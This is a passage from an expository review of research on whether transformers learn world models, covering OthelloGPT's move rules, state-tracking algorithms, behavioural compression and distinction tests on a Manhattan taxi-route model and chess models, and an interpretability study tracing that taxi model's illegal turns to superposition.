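In a finer test, Singh and colleagues took each of the 60 playable squares and chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the targeted pattern and 8% of those with the other. It fell below a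 hundredth in 7.7% and 0.8%, respectively. The contrast was weaker for squares next to the centre, perhaps because they share more neurons.

So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but not alone. In about two thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without these neurons. Some of the remaining probability must come from neurons or attention heads that the trees missed.

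### Moves that break the rules

These rules are about what a position contains and which moves it permits. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied the transitions between positions by looking at what happens in the activations when a move is illegal. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one where it traps nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

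OthelloGPT rarely makes an illegal move, but the chance of one accumulates over a game. When Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, 115 contained an illegal move, or about 0.2% per move. The network's most probable move is illegal far less often, but sampling sometimes picks an improbable one.

To test whether the activations encode rule violations, the researchers replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the residual stream at that move. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%). A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, was 78% accurate (chance is 25%).

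They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. If z is the residual stream after the sixth layer, the length of the step that it takes at move t is

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

The detector compares this length with the usual length at the same point in legal games, and compares the few steps from move t onwards with the few before. Steps tend to be unusually short around illegal moves. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure was 76% for moves that trap nothing and 60% for moves to occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75%.

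The detector may not respond to illegality as such. A move that traps nothing also flips no discs, so a network that updated its board correctly would have less to change and would probably take a shorter step. Cao and colleagues describe their result as a correlation and leave causal tests to later work. Their probes show that the activations contain information about whether a transition was allowed, but not that the network uses it.

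### Two ways to track shuffled objects

Othello is a hard place to look for a general algorithm, because the effect of a move depends on the whole board. Rearranging a row of objects is easier, because "swap the first two" means the same thing whatever order the objects are in. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, in which Li and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 100 such rearrangements, compares four algorithms that a transformer might use. Take three objects in the order ABC and four rearrangements:

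1. Swap the first two.
2. Swap the last two.
3. Swap the first two.
4. Move the first object to the end.

The *sequential* algorithm tracks the objects one rearrangement at a time: ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, BAC. Each rearrangement takes one layer, so 100 of them would need about 100 layers.

The *associative* algorithm combines the rearrangements before applying them to the objects. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 together swap the last two. A second round combines these two results, and applying the combination to ABC gives BAC. Each round doubles the number of steps combined, so seven rounds are enough for 100 rearrangements. The intermediate results are rearrangements that apply to any order of the objects, not states, so a probe looking for the objects' positions halfway through the sequence could miss what the network is computing.

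The *parity-associative* algorithm first counts swaps. Steps 1 to 3 are one swap each and step 4 amounts to two, for a total of five. An odd number of swaps can turn ABC only into BAC, ACB or CBA, which rules out half of the six possible orders. The network then finds the correct order among the three that remain by combining blocks, much as in the associative algorithm.

The *parallel* algorithm would process a sequence of any length in a fixed number of layers. Such an algorithm exists for three objects, but the researchers found no sign that any model had learned either it or the sequential algorithm.

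Several methods give consistent evidence for the two algorithms that models learn. When Li and colleagues patched activations into successive layers, the stretch of early positions that no longer affected the output grew longer at each layer, in the pattern that doubling predicts. In the parity-associative models, a probe on an early layer could decode whether the number of swaps was odd, and some attention heads attended almost only to rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. The associative models had no such heads. Each algorithm would have to produce the patterns attributed to it, but another mechanism might produce them too.

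Even the order of the training data could affect which algorithm a model learned. Researchers could also get models to use the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd.

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, then got worse abruptly. In the associative models, accuracy on the objects' order and on the parity fell at the same length. In the parity-associative models, accuracy on the order fell first and the parity stayed correct for longer, so a model could still rule out half of the possible answers but no longer reliably choose among the rest. The associative models generally handled longer sequences better. In one experiment that began with short sequences, they generalized from 25 rearrangements to 50 without further training, while the parity-associative models did not.

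The parity rule is never wrong, but it is a heuristic in the sense that it gives only part of the answer. The method for finding the rest was the weak point, and Li and colleagues describe it as brittle and perhaps partly memorised.

### Shortcuts and the numbers they have never seen

The associative algorithm is an example of a general result. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems with a finite set of states and a fixed transition rule δ:

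qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here q is the state and σ is the input. The lamp is one such system, with two states. A *shortcut* is a network that gives the right state after T inputs with far fewer than T layers. Liu and colleagues proved that every finite system has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of T. They used the construction above, in which each layer combines the effects of neighbouring blocks. Many systems also have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with T at all. One layer is enough for the lamp, because attention can add up the presses and the neurons can compute whether the total is odd.

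Transformers also found shortcuts in training. Liu and colleagues trained them on 19 systems with sequences of 100 inputs, and for every system the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. These systems included the lamp, on which Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers failed. Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state after every input, which probably made learning easier, but their training runs were still unstable.

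The lamp's shortcut is unreliable when the number of presses is unusual. If someone presses the button in about half of 100 seconds, the total is almost always between 35 and 65. The neurons learn case by case which of these totals are odd, so when someone presses the button 90 times, the network has to classify a number that was very rare in training. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as the frequency of presses moved away from the training data, and also dropped on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which don't need the total, remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers that wrote out each state as they went and attended mainly to recent text.

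The general construction doesn't help much with Othello because it needs a network whose width grows with the number of states, and some parts of the network grow with the square of that number. Three objects have six possible orders and five have 120, but Othello's 64 squares, with three possible contents each, allow up to about 10³⁰ boards, though legal play reaches only some of them. A network of practical size can't treat each board as a separate state, so it has to use the fact that a move affects only certain lines on the board. Rules about a few squares are one way to do that.

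### From many heuristics to no world model?

OthelloGPT can compute the board with many rules and still have a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, because their definition sets no condition on how the earlier layers compute the state. Some people, though, take the discovery of these rules as evidence that it has no world model, only a bag of heuristics.

The many rules seem to contribute to one shared representation of the board rather than to separate fragments, at least as far as linear probes can tell. Singh and colleagues erased the directions that a linear probe uses to read the board after the sixth layer, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three options.

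Reliability is a better reason for doubt. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that neural networks often have a real but "fractured" understanding, made up of local regularities that hold in one region and fail at its edge. In one example, a network fitted to predict Mars's position in the sky directly from the date could reproduce Tycho Brahe's observations and fill in the gaps between them, but nothing in it corresponded to an orbit. A second system, constrained to fit the same observations with an elliptical orbit, recovered a period of 687 days and an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the second system started with Kepler's main assumptions built in.

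On this view, patchworks are common because training finds them easily and creates little pressure to replace them once they work. Their weakness is that evidence for one part doesn't support the others. A network can learn the rule for the column below A4 from thousands of games and be no better prepared for the next column. If an arrangement is rare in training, the rule for it may be missing or wrong, and this won't show in the network's performance elsewhere. Freeborn still counts OthelloGPT as a case of real understanding because it tracks the state of the board and uses it.

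A good reply to the objection is that any computation of the board consists of local steps. A programmer would write the test for legal moves as a loop over squares and directions, but a processor running that program carries out one small check after another, such as whether C1 is empty, whether D2 has an opposing disc, and whether E3 has a friendly one. Someone who saw only the checks would not see the loop. A transformer has to do many of the checks at the same time, in different neurons, so there is no loop to find. A researcher should therefore expect to see neurons with local conditions whether or not the network has captured the rules of Othello.

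How well the heuristics work then depends on how many cases they cover. For legal moves, they can cover every case, because the number of patterns is limited (the 2024 analysis counted 1,036). A network that detected all these patterns would have the rule as a list of cases, and it would be right on boards it had never seen, since a new board is a new combination of the same patterns. This fits the network's success on edited boards that no legal game can reach.

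The step from moves to board is harder to be confident about. The rule for A4 is a guess that is often right, rather than one case of an exact rule, and the network depends on other rules to correct it. Coverage therefore also requires corrections for every combination of moves in which the guess fails, and nobody has a list of those combinations. The network's low error rate shows that the corrections are nearly always present in games of random legal play, which it trained on, but it is much weaker evidence about unusual games.

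Even a simple, uniform method can fail outside the training data. Transformers that counted presses and checked whether the total was odd still failed on totals they had not been trained on. OthelloGPT's patchwork of rules for an 8 × 8 board fails more completely on a 10 × 10 board because it has no neurons for the new squares, whereas a conventional program would need only one number changed. OthelloGPT has a very good model of the 8 × 8 board, but not a model of the game that it could apply to other boards.

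## Testing the world model from behaviour alone

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations and a guess about what to look for. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used only a network's outputs. They compared the continuations a network allows after a given history with those the real domain allows. By this standard, networks that almost never made an illegal move could still be badly wrong about the domain as a whole.

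### States as sets of possible futures

The method applies to any domain that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Like the systems in Liu and colleagues' work on shortcuts, such an automaton has a finite set of states and a fixed transition rule. It also has a starting state and a reject state, which it enters when a sequence breaks the rules and never leaves. For the lamp, the entry "on" leads to the reject state if the lamp is off.

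The Myhill–Nerode theorem (1957) connects these hidden states to visible sequences. In an automaton with no redundant states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. The lamp is off after the logs 11 and 00, so the same continuations can follow either. It is on after 10, so the entry "on" can follow 10 but not the other two logs. Van Rossem and Saxe used the same criterion when they checked that merged activation vectors agreed on every later output.

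A network outputs probabilities and doesn't label continuations as valid or invalid. Vafa and colleagues therefore set a threshold ε, usually 1%, and count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every token in it a probability above ε.

A network that accepts exactly the right next tokens after every valid history has recovered the whole automaton, because a sequence is valid if each of its steps is valid. But a network that is nearly always right about the next token may still be far from recovering it.

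### A model that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues show why with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, and may choose any column that isn't full. The game continues until the grid is full, even if a player gets four in a row. Only the column heights affect what can happen next, so they are the state.

Now take a model that ignores all the moves so far and gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the columns are 1,000 high, each can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and 1,000 of these 1,001 heights leave room for another. Counting every combination of heights equally, the share of boards with room in every column is

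(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

On more than 99% of boards, any move this model predicts is legal, though the model has no information about the board at all.

Longer continuations can distinguish states that allow the same next moves. Suppose that column 1 holds 990 discs on one board and 997 on another, and the other columns are empty on both. Every next move is legal on both boards. The shortest continuation that separates them is four more discs in column 1, which fit on the first board but not on the second. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are valid from both states the *interior* for that pair of states. The *boundary* consists of the continuations that are valid from both states until the last step, which is valid from only one. In one of their examples, the interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of length 29.

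### Compression and distinction

Two tests follow from the theorem. The *compression* test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether the model accepts different continuations after two histories that lead to different states, and whether those differences are the correct ones.

A version of the game with two columns (A and B) and three rows illustrates both. The histories AB and BA each leave one disc in each column, so two more discs fit in column A either way. If a model accepts the continuation AA after AB but rejects it after BA, it fails the compression test.

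The histories AB and AA illustrate distinction. AA leaves two discs in column A and none in column B. Both columns have room on both boards, so the next move alone can't separate them. The boundary consists of six continuations that are valid after AB but not after AA: AA, ABA, BAA, ABBA, BABA and BBAA. The last disc in each would overfill column A on the AA board.

Suppose a model gets the three shortest of these right but rejects the other three after both histories. Its *recall*, the share of the true boundary that it finds, is 3/6. Suppose it also accepts ABB after the history AB but wrongly rejects it after AA. It then separates the histories by four continuations, of which three are correct, so its *precision* is 3/4.

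Both tests are necessary. The model that ignores the board passes every compression test because it accepts the same continuations after any history, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every history as a separate state would pass the distinction test but fail the compression test.

A full boundary is usually too large to compute, so Vafa and colleagues sample continuations instead. To test compression, they generate 30 continuations from the model after one history in a pair and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any token in any of the 30.

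### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a taxi's starting point, its destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE E", and an end marker. No intersection has two streets leaving in the same direction, so the starting point and the directions determine where the taxi is. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states.

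Vafa and colleagues built three training sets:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the pickup and dropoff points of a real taxi ride.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes, computed in the same way after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic.
- *Random walks*: 91 million routes that chose each turn at random.

They trained a 12-layer transformer on the shortest paths and 48-layer transformers on the other two sets. Later researchers named the network trained on random walks TaxiGPT. For new pairs of start and destination, all three networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

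| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. TaxiGPT almost never treated two different states as the same, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. This failure appeared only in longer continuations, and TaxiGPT's compression score on a single next turn was 100%.

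The amount of training doesn't explain the advantage of random walks. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had the same design as TaxiGPT and processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for TaxiGPT.

The low scores of the two shortest-path networks are harder to interpret. Their training data contains neither turns into a wall nor legal but roundabout routes. A network that had the right map but had also learned to take short routes would reject many continuations that the map allows, and these rejections would count as mistakes in the distinction test. TaxiGPT's training data did not favour short routes, so its compression score of 0.50 is the clearest sign of a problem.

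That score depends heavily on the threshold. In a smaller run, TaxiGPT scored 0.16 with ε at 10%, 0.46 at 1%, and 0.99 at 0.0001%. At the lowest threshold the network accepts almost anything, and its distinction recall drops to 0.11. With ε at 0.01%, it scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks are incoherent at every setting, but the result at 0.01% is a much milder failure than the headline figure suggests.

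The test is also strict because one rejected token fails a pair. If each of the 30 continuations has 30 turns, the network must accept all 900 turns to pass. A network that correctly accepted each turn 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 41% of pairs (0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41).

### Drawing the map from the routes

To see what kind of mistakes the networks made, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map on which the networks' routes would be valid. They had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, many of them farther apart than the pairs in training. A program followed each route through the real intersections, using real streets where it could. When a network took a turn that didn't exist, the program added a street in that direction and chose the endpoint that made as many of the following turns valid as possible. It could not add two streets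 in the same direction from one intersection or, in the main version, any street longer than half a mile.

The map drawn from TaxiGPT's routes looked little like Manhattan. It had streets labelled north-west that led east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers.

A network with a perfect map might still produce routes that yield an inaccurate drawing if it made occasional errors. About 20% of TaxiGPT's routes were invalid, so as a control the researchers took valid routes and randomly changed a direction in 20% of them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so TaxiGPT's errors are not isolated errors like these. They could still come from a network that has a perfect map but gets the taxi's position wrong and continues from there, because one such mistake can make a whole run of turns invalid.

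### Detours

The researchers also tested whether the networks could recover from a change of route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn while keeping the destination within reach.

Without detours, the shortest-path network completed 99% of its rides validly. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. Test rides averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third would have had at least one detour at the 1% setting (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). Since the success rate fell by 30 percentage points, a single detour seems to have made most of the affected rides invalid. No streets were closed, although MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes the 1% setting as closing 1% of them.

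TaxiGPT was far more robust than the shortest-path network. It completed 97% of its rides when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random legal ones, and 74% when they replaced three quarters. When they instead replaced three quarters with the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability, it completed 51%. Random walks contain wrong turns and loops, so a ride with detours still resembles TaxiGPT's training data. A shortest path never doubles back, so a single detour can put the shortest-path network in a situation unlike any it trained on.

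These scores also depend on how long the network trains and on its objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks for six passes through the data, because performance was still changing after the single pass used in 2024. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of rides with random detours on three quarters of the turns. They also trained a transformer with an added objective, which trains the network so that its next activations can be predicted from its current activations and the next token. That transformer scored 0.71 for compression and completed 95% of the rides.

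Vafa and colleagues took the agreement between their metrics and the detour results as support for the metrics. In the later experiment by Teoh and colleagues, the two were less closely related. A transformer trained to predict several tokens ahead also completed 95% of rides with detours, but its compression score was 0.64, no better than the ordinary transformer's. Training with another objective that covered several future tokens gave a compression score of only 0.32 and a detour score of 87%.

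### Othello games and seating puzzles

The same tests separate the two versions of OthelloGPT much more sharply than the share of legal moves does. In Othello, two openings lead to the same state if they produce the same board. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each version's moves with random legal ones, 97% of games stayed legal for the version trained on random games, compared with 5% for the version trained on championship games.

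Vafa told MIT that random players show a network the full range of possible moves, "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this variety, because the collection of random games was also more than 100 times larger than the collection of championship games.

The near-perfect scores on random games are relevant to the earlier debate about heuristics. Whatever local rules OthelloGPT uses, their results combine well enough that the model almost always allows the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same board.

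Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on a puzzle in which statements describe how three people are seated in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements consistent with the statements so far. "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" allow only one arrangement, and "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3" allow only that same one, so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either pair. The models could reason in writing before they answered.

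When the statements fixed everyone's seat, the models solved between 77% and 100% of the puzzles. Their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and their distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest compression score.

A model could get scores like these even if most of its answers were correct. The researchers tested each pair of histories with five further statements, and a pair failed if the model's verdicts for the two histories differed on any statement. A model whose verdicts were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 0.37. Newer models have superseded all eight, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

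### Chess without a threshold

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids the threshold by testing a narrower property, soundness. A model is *sound* if the move it chooses after any legal history is legal. Soundness doesn't require a complete model of the rules, because a sound model may still reject some legal moves. But a single illegal move after a legal history proves that a model isn't sound, whatever probability the model gave that move.

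To find such a game, they had a program play legal moves as white against the model. Their strongest opponent checks every legal move and plays the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. They compared it with weaker opponents, including one that plays random moves and one that plays the move to which the model gives the lowest probability, as in the adversarial detours.

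Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of six collections of chess games and four training objectives. The best model chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games, yet none of the 24 was sound. For example, the model trained on ten million random games to predict the next token chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in test games. The strongest opponent forced this model into an error in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that played random moves and 52% for one that played the least likely moves. About half of the errors the strongest opponent forced were wrong predictions that the game had ended, and the rest were illegal moves.

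A model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed much more robust, with errors in fewer than 40% of games against the strongest opponent. These games began with ten moves from the model's training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that a model that imitates sensible play tends to steer games back towards familiar positions, so they began new games with random legal moves instead. After 30 random moves by each player, the share of games with an error rose to 86%.

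Training on random games therefore has a less clear advantage in chess than in Manhattan or Othello. The Lichess model looked sounder than the random-game model when games began in a familiar way, but lost much of that apparent soundness when they began in an unfamiliar way.

### What a failure leaves open

Behavioural tests can show conclusively that a system is unreliable. If it makes an illegal move after a legal history, the system as a whole doesn't follow the rules, and we can establish this without access to its activations. Passing is weaker evidence of reliability, because the tests cover only the histories and continuations that someone tried. Passing also doesn't show how the system works. A conventional program with an explicit board would pass every test here, as would a lookup table large enough to cover every case.

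The cause of a failure is harder to identify. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the chess errors by type. If a model tries to move a piece from an empty square or move its opponent's piece, it probably has the board wrong. If it moves a piece that can't legally move, or jumps over another piece, it may either have the board wrong or misapply the rules to the correct board. These ambiguous errors were among the most common in every model. Game length was another cause of failure, as many of the models suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in their training data.

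Balogh and Jelasity used probes to look for the cause of the errors. One of their opponents chose moves that made a probe misread the board. It confused the probe but was often among the weakest opponents at forcing errors from the model. About 86% of the illegal moves it forced from the model trained on ten million random games were also illegal on the probe's board, so a misread board could not explain them. They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of their models. However, their probes read the last layer. Editing the board at that layer had no effect in OthelloGPT, even though that network used the board in earlier layers.

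TaxiGPT's failures are ambiguous in the same way. A driver would take turns that don't exist if the map were wrong, or if the map were perfect but the driver had lost track of the taxi's position. When Vafa and colleagues write that their networks are "very far from recovering the true street map", they blame the map for errors that could come from a failure to use it. The routes alone can't show which explanation is right. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that TaxiGPT's activations encoded the correct intersection after both histories in a pair, even when the pair failed the compression test.

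## The taxi model examined from the inside

To find out whether TaxiGPT's illegal turns come from a bad map or from losing track of the taxi, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the network Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks. They found a largely correct map of Manhattan and traced most of the illegal turns to errors about the taxi's position.

### Reading the position and changing it

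They first needed a direction in the activations for each intersection. They averaged the residual stream over many moments when the taxi was at intersection v, which gives cᵥ, and subtracted the average over all intersections, c̄:

uᵥ = cᵥ − c̄

They located the taxi in a new ride by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this was right 99.7% of the time. Accuracy was at least 90% for 99.6% of intersections and 78% for the worst one.

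To find out whether the network uses this position, they "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the first move of a ride takes the taxi to X, one block west of its destination, so that the next turn should be east. Another intersection, T, is one block south of the destination, and from there the next turn should be north. The researchers left the list of moves alone and edited the activations at layer 11:

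h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

In 200 scenes of this kind, the network's next turn after the edit was right for T 93% of the time. It was never right for T without the edit, and it was right 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of randomly chosen intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of the 4,202 intersections that the researchers could test. The encoded position is therefore deployable, since changing it changes the network's next turn to match the real streets.

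### Recovering the streets

A map has to distinguish intersections and also show which intersection each turn leads to. Beckmann and colleagues tested for these transitions in two ways.

In the first test, researchers replaced the activations from the start of a ride with averages to remove information about any particular route. They then added the activation direction for one intersection, gave the network a single move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

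In the second test, they trained eight linear probes on the activations from ordinary rides, one for each compass direction. Each probe had to predict where a turn in its direction would lead, including turns the taxi didn't take. At intersections left out of the probes' training, 89.2% of the predictions were correct, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

Both results are missing some streets, and it's unclear whether the network hasn't learned them or the tests fail to detect them. The intervention test in particular seems to miss streets that a network has learned. When the researchers followed a smaller network through training, its top-five score on this test fell from 59% to 32% between steps 30,000 and 300,000, while its score on the probe test rose from 72% to 83%. They suspect that the intervention test's artificial setup, which gives the network only one earlier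 position to look at, suits the network less and less as its method of tracking the taxi develops. A low score on this test is therefore only weak evidence that a network doesn't encode the streets, though a high score is good evidence that it does.

### Keeping track of the taxi

The network mostly relies on positions it has already computed to work out its current one, although it could in principle add up all the moves since the start at every turn. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from all earlier points in rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection dropped from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60% when they kept only the most recent earlier position, 92% when they kept the last six, and 99% when they kept the last twenty. Erasing the record of the moves but leaving the positions had almost no effect.

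The network keeps a running estimate and checks it against a window of recent estimates. This is more like a driver remembering the last few corners than the doubling method that Li and colleagues found in networks that track shuffled objects.

### The goal compass

Knowing the streets is enough to avoid illegal turns, but not to reach a destination. For that the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a two-dimensional plane in the activations in which the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its goal. To find it, they sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the true bearing of the goal, averaged the activations in each group, and combined the averages into two axes, one weighted by the cosine of the bearing and one by the sine. With the activations h centred on their overall average, the bearing is then

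θ = atan2(h · v_sin, h · v_cos)

On new rides this was off by a median of 18 degrees. When the researchers set the compass to a bearing they chose, the taxi's overall heading over the next 12 moves also differed from that bearing by a median of 18 degrees.

When the compass was removed, the share of rides that reached goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of the turns were still legal. This shows that the model's ability to reach a goal is largely separate from its ability to stay on real Manhattan streets.

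Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. The network learned from random walks, so its routes to a goal averaged 3.7 times the shortest distance. Pushing the activations along this direction cut the average to 1.26 times, while the share of rides ending at the goal fell from 95% to 89%. The network could therefore already find short routes, even though its training didn't favor them.

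### How an illegal turn happens

If the map is this good, the illegal turns need another explanation, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to superposition. The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly in a 244-dimensional subspace of the 1,600-dimensional residual stream, so they overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart.

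At any moment, each intersection gets a reading, which is how far the activations point in its direction. Let w be the reading for the true intersection. A wrong intersection whose direction has cosine c with the true one automatically gets a reading of about w · c, plus or minus some noise. For the wrong intersection to overtake the true one, the noise has to add more than

w(1 − c)

In ordinary conditions w is around 500, so an almost unrelated intersection, with c = 0.08, would need 460 from noise to overtake the true one. Typical noise is 56, so this practically never happens. If w falls to 171, the same intersection needs only 157, or 2.8 times the typical noise. If the noise were independent and bell-shaped, about one direction in 400 would exceed that by chance, and with more than 4,500 directions, about a dozen wrong intersections would overtake the true one. This calculation is rough,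 since overlapping directions don't have independent noise, but it explains why a code can work almost perfectly at one signal strength and break down at a third of it.

The signal becomes this weak mainly when a ride has gone on for a long time and the goal is still far away. This was common in the rides Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map, where start and goal were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Moments when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of training-like rides and 5.4% of these longer ones, yet 57% of the illegal turns in the longer rides happened then. Overall, 8.5% of the longer rides contained an illegal turn, and about another 10% had no illegal turn but failed to reach the goal.

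When the researchers replaced only a ride's destination with a more distant one, the signal for the taxi's current position weakened in 87% of cases. It is unclear why, since a driver's knowledge of the current corner shouldn't depend on where the trip ends.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what had gone wrong in the activations just before. Three situations show how the damage grows as the signal weakens (the figures are medians):

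| Situation | Strength of true signal | Cosine of the wrong intersection with the true one | Legal turns in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip that does no harm | 360 | 0.65 | All |
| Slip that leads to an illegal turn | 244 | 0.38 | A third |
| Complete corruption | 171 | 0.08 | None |

Harmful slips accounted for 25% of the illegal turns and complete corruption for 29%. In another 24%, the true intersection still had the highest reading, but wrong ones were active enough to push the output towards a turn that was legal only at those intersections. A further 16% came late in rides where a signal to stop had become active and noise was unusually strong. Most of the rest were improbable turns that came up when the researchers sampled from the network's predictions.

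The evidence for this explanation includes edits to the network's states as well as correlations. When Beckmann and colleagues weakened the signal and added noise in states where the network had the right position, it began to make illegal turns. When they added the direction of a particular wrong intersection to such states, up to 48% of the network's turns became illegal, and all of these turns were legal at the added intersection. Clearing the noise just before a real failure cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

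A detour takes the taxi to the same place by a different route. A single forced turn barely disturbs the position signal. But repeatedly forcing the turns to which the network assigns the lowest probability weakens the signal, both because these turns keep taking the taxi away from its goal and because they produce a route that a random walk would almost never take.

### Why many slips are harmless

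The first row of the table describes a network that represents the taxi in the wrong place but still makes a legal turn. This works because intersections with the same set of legal turns, such as two corners where a taxi can go only north or east, tend to have similar directions, even if they are miles apart. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their sets of legal turns and found that 91% of intersections had a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's.

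Noise is most likely to make the network mistake the true intersection for one whose direction is close to it, and such intersections are likely to allow the same turns. If the network confuses two intersections where the taxi can go north or east, it will still make a legal move. Its recent positions then help to correct the estimate. In the long rides, the network misidentified the intersection on 1.5% of moves, and it found the right one again within five moves about two thirds of the time.

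Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement *affordance packing*, an affordance being an action that a situation makes possible. One drawback is that corners with similar directions are easier to confuse. The grouping probably didn't arise as a protection against errors, because in the smaller network that they followed through training, it appeared early, when the network could already predict legal turns well but could not yet tell individual intersections apart. Corners with the same legal turns call for similar predictions, so grouping them is an easy first step. The researchers suggest that the protection may be one reason the grouping largely persisted afterwards, but their results don't establish that.

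Overlap can also help when features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that, in small networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, such features can overlap so that each strengthens the other's signal. The taxi model can't benefit in this way, because a taxi is never at two intersections at once.

When a task requires several features at once, overlap between them can cause errors. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used overlap to predict which combinations of concepts a language model would get wrong, without testing the combinations. For questions in Spanish about the capital of Spain, they measured one direction for the fact, using an English prompt, and another for the language, using other Spanish text. The closer the two directions were, the less reliably models combined the concepts. The same pattern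 appeared in questions that need two facts in a row, and in small networks they trained on commands such as "jump twice". Their evidence is a ranking of combinations by risk, which is weaker than the edits to TaxiGPT, but it suggests that interference causes errors well outside toy maps.

### The compression test again

Vafa and colleagues took TaxiGPT's low compression score as a failure to recognise that the two routes in a pair end in the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked this by reading the network's position at the end of both routes in 146 pairs. It was correct for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

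The failures come later in the continuations used to score a pair. Many of these are dozens of moves long and take the taxi into the same late, distant situations where the position signal fades. More than a quarter of the continuations contained an illegal turn. A pair fails if the network makes such a turn after one route and assigns it a low probability after the other, even though both began from the right intersection.

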